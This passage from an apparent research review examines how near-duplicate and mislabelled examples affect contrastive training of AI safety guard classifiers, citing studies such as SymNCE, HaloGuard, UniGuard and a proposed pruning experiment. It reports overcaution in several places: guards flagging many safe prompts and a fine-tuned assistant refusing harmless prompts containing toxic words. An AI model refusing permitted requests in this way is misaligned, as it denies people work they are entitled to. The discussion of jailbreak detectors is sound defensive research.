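The random loss is the average loss when the positives come from the whole dataset regardless of class. At γ = 10%, training minimises 0.64 times the clean loss plus 0.36 times the random loss. If the random loss were the same for every encoder, it would not affect which encoder is best, and the loss would be noise-tolerant for any γ below 50%. With C classes, this limit becomes (C − 1)/C.

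The standard supervised contrastive loss fails this condition because its random loss depends on the encoder. Cui and colleagues therefore add a second loss that swaps the positives and negatives in the formula, and they call the sum SymNCE. As the numbers of positives and negatives grow without limit, the encoder-dependent parts of the two random losses cancel. The second loss still pulls positives in and pushes negatives away, but it pulls the anchor mainly towards its closest positive, which is more likely than the others to have a correct label.

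They tested it on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after replacing a share of the labels with random wrong ones. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | Standard contrastive | SymNCE | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | Standard contrastive | SymNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 64.4 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| 20% | 85.2 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 47.2 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
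| 40% | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.3 | 37.3 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| 60% | 72.0 | 61.8 | 80.9 | 27.3 | 38.7 | 43.4 |
| 80% | 41.4 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |

When 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, performance fell 6.0 points with the standard contrastive loss and 3.3 with SymNCE. On CIFAR-100, SymNCE led by 3.3 points at the same noise rate, but it led by 2.3 with clean labels, so only about a point of the lead reflects tolerance of label errors. Cui and colleagues chose the weight of the second loss by validation, but the guarantee applies only at full weight.

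Tolerance of wrong labels can also reduce accuracy. An older robust loss, RINCE, reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10 with 80% wrong labels, far above SymNCE, but only 86.2% with clean labels. A developer with a few per cent of wrong labels would lose accuracy by using RINCE.

Errors in safety data are less random than in these tests. The theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which is false if the labelling model misclassifies prompts because of unusual wording. If it labels every burglary request that mentions a holiday as safe, the wrong labels are consistent with one another, and the loss doesn't favour the correct ones. The closest "safe" example to the mislabelled paraphrase may also be the lockout prompt or another labelling error, so the second loss could pull the paraphrase in the wrong direction.

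Two of the image tests used label errors that were less random. When Cui and colleagues swapped labels only between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, SymNCE's lead on CIFAR-10 at a 20% swap rate shrank from 2.7 points to 0.9, although these swaps affected only half the classes. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with an estimated 40% of labels wrong, SymNCE scored 65.2% and the standard loss scored 62.5%.

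Their analysis also leaves out the collision between close negatives. It draws negatives from the whole dataset regardless of label, so a wrong label can do harm only by creating a false positive. CoSENT chooses its negative pairs by label, so the analysis doesn't cover it.

### Conflicting copies in an image dataset

Duplicates with conflicting labels also appear in standard image data. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) studied how a model can choose which images people should label next, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Exact hashing found 51 pairs of identical files within the training set, 43 of which had conflicting class labels. Another five pairs matched a training image with a validation image, and all five had conflicting labels.

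Some of these conflicts may not be errors, since a photograph of two objects could fit two classes. One would expect such a high share of conflicts, 43 out of 51, if someone had already removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. A safety pipeline that deduplicates its safe and unsafe examples separately would also leave duplicates with conflicting labels.

Alqithami checked whether the duplicates affected the study's conclusions by dropping the five validation images from the evaluation, which left 4,995. The method's advantage over its main baseline stayed at 1.74 points on one network and moved from 1.83 to 1.84 on the other. But Alqithami did not retrain any model without the 43 conflicting pairs in the training data, so the check doesn't show whether pruning them would help. Even a direct comparison might not detect a difference, because the pairs contain at most 86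 images.

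## Experiments on safety models: keeping, adding or separating close pairs

No published experiment appears to have removed the cross-label paraphrases from a contrastively trained guard's data and kept everything else the same. The closest experiments added contrast pairs, removed them, or changed the loss applied to them. Some used assistants or image models instead of text guards, and many changed several things at once.

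### Adding safe counterparts to unsafe examples

The closest controlled test, in *SafetyPairs* (2025), used images. The paper describes a method that makes an unsafe image safe by changing only the feature that breaks the policy. The researchers trained linear probes (linear classifiers on top of a frozen encoder) on small samples of LlavaGuard, a dataset of safe and unsafe images. Probes whose training data included the edited safe images did better on held-out LlavaGuard images than probes trained on ordinary, unpaired examples.

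This result favours keeping contrast pairs, since the comparison probes were also trained on safe and unsafe images, but without close counterparts. However, the encoder was frozen and its embeddings could not change, so the test doesn't show whether such pairs would disturb contrastive training. The benefit may also shrink in larger training sets.

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) comes closer to contrastive training. Its dataset for training assistants that can read images pairs each preferred image with a rejected one, and an extra loss acts on those pairs. In one test, the researchers removed both the pairs and the extra loss. In two others, they kept the loss but replaced each rejected image with a random 20% or 50% crop of the preferred one. The assistant trained on the real pairs balanced safety and over-refusal better than all three of these versions, especially at higher levels of safety.

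A crop often shows much the same thing as the original, so separating the two is a little like separating the burglary prompt from its paraphrase. Pairs seem to help more when the two items differ in a relevant way. This doesn't show that irrelevant pairs do harm. For that, the cropped versions would have to do worse than the version with no pairs.

Two results from text assistants also support keeping close examples. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) compares several versions of a contrastive defence, and the best one added hard negatives found by an adversarial search. *Palette* (2026) describes a way to relax selected safety rules for authorised users. It reports that leaving closely related forbidden topics out of training weakened refusals, while leaving out distant topics did not. Neither experiment removed individual pairs.

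### HaloGuard's benign twins

Astroware AI built HaloGuard's training set around contrast pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the company divided its policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories and wrote a benign counterpart for every harmful one. Each harmful subcategory lists the words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate uses include analysing a fire investigation report. A language model writes a harmful prompt and its benign twin in a single call, so the two share style and vocabulary but differ in intent.

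The twins take one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or crime detection, so they are less similar to their originals than the burglary and lockout prompts are to each other. A twin for the burglary prompt might be a question about how investigators recognise forced entry, which differs from the original in more than one detail. A pruning rule with a high similarity threshold would probably keep most such pairs.

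The finished set has 1,259,451 prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to the boundary of some policy, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. Astroware puts a prompt, its twin, and all their translations and disguised versions in the same split. If a pair were divided between the training and test data, the test score would partly reflect whether the guard had seen the topic before.

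HaloGuard's average F1 on seven public benchmarks was 90.9 with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.1 with 4 billion, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards. The smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The paper gives these error rates for the larger version as 4.7% and 7.7% in one place but 3.5% and 9.6% in another. The extra size mainly helps the guard catch harmful prompts if the first pair is correct, but only reduces false alarms if the second is.

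*HaloGuard 1.0* does not isolate the effect of the twins. Astroware reports no version trained without them, or with as many unrelated harmless prompts in their place. HaloGuard also differs from the other guards in its base model, its policy and the rest of its data. That data drew on the training splits of WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat, and HaloGuard led the other guards on the same three collections' test sets. Astroware trained HaloGuard with next-token cross-entropy, so its scores are not evidence of how twins affect training with a contrastive loss.

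The multilingual results suggest that close pairs are not enough to prevent false alarms. Astroware translated both halves of the pairs, but the smaller version of its guard still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. Astroware's own figures contradict its explanation, which is a shortage of harmful training examples in those two groups. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard flagged 22.5% of safe prompts. Boundary prompts made up 55.4% of the Indic data, a larger share than in any other group.

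HaloGuard shows that a guard can perform well with contrast pairs left in its training data, which is weak evidence for keeping them and no evidence for pruning. The scores in *Shieldstral* are similarly limited as evidence because they combine the effects of building contrast pairs and removing examples with disputed labels.

### UniGuard with and without its contrastive loss

UniGuard does use a contrastive loss. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3Guard model on 8,482 texts made from their 1,000 safety cases. Each batch of 32 contains two versions of each of 16 cases, so an anchor has at most one positive and at least 30 negatives, close to the numbers in the earlier worked example. At UniGuard's temperature of 0.07, the mislabelled paraphrase in that example would receive about 99% of the softmax weight.

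The full training objective has three terms: ordinary classification, the contrastive loss, and a calibration loss that adjusts the guard's confidence to match how reliably it judges different versions of the same case. Pham and colleagues tested removing terms and replacing the contrastive loss with each of four alternatives. The table gives the guards' F1 scores, averaged over three benchmarks whose formats or policies were absent from training.

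| Training objective | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All three terms | 68.7 |
| No contrastive loss | 48.2 |
| No calibration loss | 69.2 |
| Classification only | 55.7 |
| Triplet loss instead | 69.1 |
| Consistency loss instead | 68.4 |
| One prototype per case instead | 65.6 |
| One prototype per label instead | 49.6 |

Removing the contrastive loss cut the average by 20.5 points. Some of that drop came from the calibration loss, which made the guard worse when the contrastive loss was absent. When neither version used the calibration loss, the contrastive loss raised the average by 13.5 points.

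The consistency loss has no negatives and only trains the guard to make similar predictions for different versions of a case, yet it came within a point of the contrastive loss, with or without calibration. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pulling versions of one case together, while the classification loss keeps safe and unsafe texts apart. The worst alternative pulled every example towards the average of all examples with its label, and did worse than the classification loss alone.

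These results support keeping several versions of a text when they share a correct label. If a pruning program treated all versions of each case as duplicates and kept only one, UniGuard's contrastive loss would have no positives. But the versions that helped most differed in format, not just wording. Removing the single-agent logs from training lowered scores by 3.2 points on average, while removing the plain user prompts lowered them by only 0.2. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and replies, UniGuard's F1 was 0.35 points below that of the model it started from, so a guard that reads only prompts might gain little.

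The experiment cannot show whether contrast pairs help or hurt, because Pham and colleagues never tested negatives from the same case separately from negatives from other cases.

### Benign prompts that resemble attacks

Qiu and Li provide better evidence about lookalikes in contrastive training. They adapted an encoder to WildJailbreak using only its adversarial prompts, which include harmless requests that look like attacks. Training still worked with these lookalikes in the data, raising the detector's accuracy by 16.5 percentage points to 95.2%, and the detector wrongly flagged only 4.9% of benign test prompts. But the lookalikes may share an attack's style rather than its topic, so many are probably less similar to any one harmful prompt than the lockout prompt is to the burglary prompt.

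The detector did worse on TomGibbs, a set of multi-turn conversations. The benign test conversations include 168 that are completely benign and 160 that are "semi-benign", which contain harmful or toxic words but have harmless goals. When the detector scored each conversation turn by turn, with the earlier turns included, it flagged 45% of the semi-benign conversations and none of the completely benign ones.

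The scoring rule probably explains part of this difference. A conversation counted as flagged if any turn crossed the threshold, and Qiu and Li had chosen that threshold using complete prompts. When they gave the detector each example as one complete prompt, it flagged 36 of the 328 benign examples. Even if all 36 were semi-benign, the false-alarm rate for that group would be 22.5%, half the rate in the turn-by-turn test.

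Training a detector on one dataset's lookalikes also may not prepare it for another's. A detector trained on WildGuardMix flagged 42% of the benign TomGibbs prompts, compared with 11% for the detector trained on TomGibbs itself.

This study supports neither pruning nor keeping close pairs, because every encoder was trained on whatever close pairs its dataset contained. An encoder trained without the semi-benign examples would have shown what they contribute. The results also come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods could be noise.

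### Training guards to score paraphrases alike

A developer can also keep the paraphrases and train the guard to score them alike. Pinneri and Louizos, who had found that rewording a reply could change a guard's verdict, trained the same six guards this way. A language model rewrites each reply in several ways, then checks the rewrites and discards any whose meaning has changed. The guard scores the remaining versions, and training moves all the scores towards a shared target. The process needs no human labels.

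The choice of target matters. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean or median score, the guards became more consistent partly by rating more replies safe, and their accuracy fell by 0.6% to 1.5% of its original value. Their preferred target depends on how the scores are spread, after conversion to log-odds:

- If a few versions score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile.
- If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile.
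- If the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th percentile.

The table gives the results with this target, all as percentages. A reply counts as flipped if at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. The flip rate is an average over replies that the guard first rated unsafe, uncertain and safe. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails.

| Guard | Flipped before | Flipped after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
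|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 | 24.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 | 18.2 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 | 9.1 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 | 15.2 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 | 15.7 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 | 6.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 |

All six guards became more consistent, and five became more accurate. The improvement was more uneven in writing styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips fell in all six guards for replies they had confidently rated unsafe, but rose in three for replies they had confidently rated safe.

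This supports keeping paraphrases, as SEA-Guard's pipeline does, and giving them the same verdict. Pinneri and Louizos did not compare their method with training on one version of each reply, so their work does not test pruning. The shared target comes from the guard's own scores, so a guard that misclassifies most versions of a reply will learn to misclassify them all.

Contrast pairs would be at risk if the judge mistook them for paraphrases. On a standard set of sentence pairs graded by people, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were close in meaning (rated at least 4 out of 5). Accepting only pairs the judge was almost certain about raised this to 92%, but the judge then found just 6.5% of the true matches.

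One of the paper's examples shows the risk. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in." a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." a score of 0.90. After training the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the guard rated both unsafe. But the two sentences differ in meaning, because the second allows authorised people in. Training brought the scores closer together by making the guard flag an ordinary security instruction, and it could make the guard flag the lockout prompt too.

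### A case where added lookalikes reduced safety

An older experiment seems to favour leaving lookalikes out. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), Lu, Sinha and Varakantham fine-tuned Llama 7B, a 2023 model, to be a safer assistant. Their training set combined ordinary instructions with 1,000 toxic prompts and harmful answers, and a special loss taught the model to avoid answers similar to the harmful ones.

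The resulting assistant also refused harmless prompts that contained toxic words. To correct this, the researchers took words from the toxic prompts and had a language model write five harmless prompts around each word, 3,335 prompts in all. Mixtral, a model without safety training, wrote the answers. Adding these examples made the assistant's replies to toxic prompts more harmful with both of the losses they used. When they increased the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the assistant sometimes replied in languages other than English.

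They suspect that the machine-written text damaged the model, which would have nothing to do with similarity. They did not run a control with 3,335 machine-written answers to unrelated prompts, which could have tested this. The lookalikes also outnumbered the toxic prompts by more than three to one, so the model was trained on far more examples of answering prompts that contained toxic words than of avoiding a harmful answer.

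Another possible cause of the result is mislabelled examples rather than real contrast pairs. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham do not describe checking that all 3,335 prompts were harmless, and Mixtral answered almost anything, so any harmful prompt among them would have taught the assistant to comply. Discernment via Contrastive Refinement later reduced over-refusal with 250 hand-checked lookalikes, with little or no loss of safety. The 2024 result is a reason to check machine-written lookalikes before using them, but weak evidence for pruning correctly labelled ones.

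### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment to settle this would prune mislabelled paraphrases and contrast pairs separately. If deleting the mislabelled paraphrases lowered a guard's error rate by one point and deleting the contrast pairs raised it by one point, an experiment that deleted both would show no effect, and a developer might conclude that neither kind matters.

The researchers would first choose one policy and search a training set for close texts with different labels, using a low threshold so as to miss few of them. At least two people would read every pair and decide whether the texts mean the same under the policy, and if so, which label is wrong. Ambiguous pairs would stay in every version of the training set. The researchers would then train guards on these versions:

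| Change to the training set | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delete mislabelled paraphrases | Random deletion | The benefit of pruning errors |
| Correct mislabelled paraphrases | Deleting them | Whether the texts are worth keeping |
| Delete one text from each contrast pair | Random deletion | The value of contrast pairs |
| Delete one text from every pair, of either kind | Random deletion | The effect of a rule that uses only similarity |
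| Delete wrongly labelled texts with no close neighbour | Deleting mislabelled paraphrases | Whether closeness makes a wrong label worse |
| Delete nothing, but never push mislabelled pairs apart | The full set | The harm done by the push itself |

Random deletion has to remove the same number of examples, with the same mix of labels, sources and lengths. If the researchers deleted mostly safe prompts like the lockout prompt, the remaining data would contain a larger share of unsafe prompts, and the guard might flag more requests for that reason alone. Every guard should also train for the same number of steps, since a smaller set makes each epoch shorter.

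The result could depend on how the program forms batches. With ordinary shuffling, the last comparison in the table might find no effect simply because the two examples in a pair almost never appeared in the same batch. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with hard-negative mining and count how often they do. Recording the pairs' gradients and the variation in the loss would show whether close pairs destabilise training. Another run with cross-entropy alone would show whether any effect is specific to contrastive losses.

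Natural labelling errors are realistic, but there may be too few of them to produce a measurable effect. A second version of the experiment could start with a carefully checked set and add mislabelled paraphrases until they made up 1%, 5% or 10% of it. Some of these sets should have random errors and others consistent ones, such as a "safe" label on every burglary request that mentions a holiday.

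The experiments should use three test sets. The first should contain new contrast pairs, with a pair counted as correct only if the guard classifies both prompts correctly. The second should contain reworded versions of the mislabelled training prompts, to show whether the guard has learned the wrong labels. The third should contain ordinary prompts, relabelled under the chosen policy. Except in the second set, related prompts should not be split between the training and test data, as is the case in HaloGuard's data. The researchers should compare how many harmful prompts the guards miss at the same false-alarm rate, so that a guard cannot look better merely by flagging more prompts.

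Small test sets would not be enough to measure the effect of pruning. If pruning cut the error rate on contrast pairs from 10% to 8%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points with 250 test pairs, which is larger than the difference itself, and about 0.9 points with 2,000. These figures treat the two guards' errors as independent. Testing both guards on the same pairs would usually make the comparison somewhat more precise. Results also vary between training runs, so each version should be trained with several random seeds.

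The computing is manageable. Astroware trained the smaller HaloGuard on 1.2 million examples in eight hours with two H100 processors. Training a guard of that size with five seeds on each of ten versions of the data (the full set, the six changed versions and three sizes of random deletion) would take 400 hours on two such processors for each choice of loss and batching. Two people reading 10,000 candidate pairs, at a minute per pair each, would need 333 hours in total. A small sentence encoder like Qiu and Li's would reduce the computing but not the reading.
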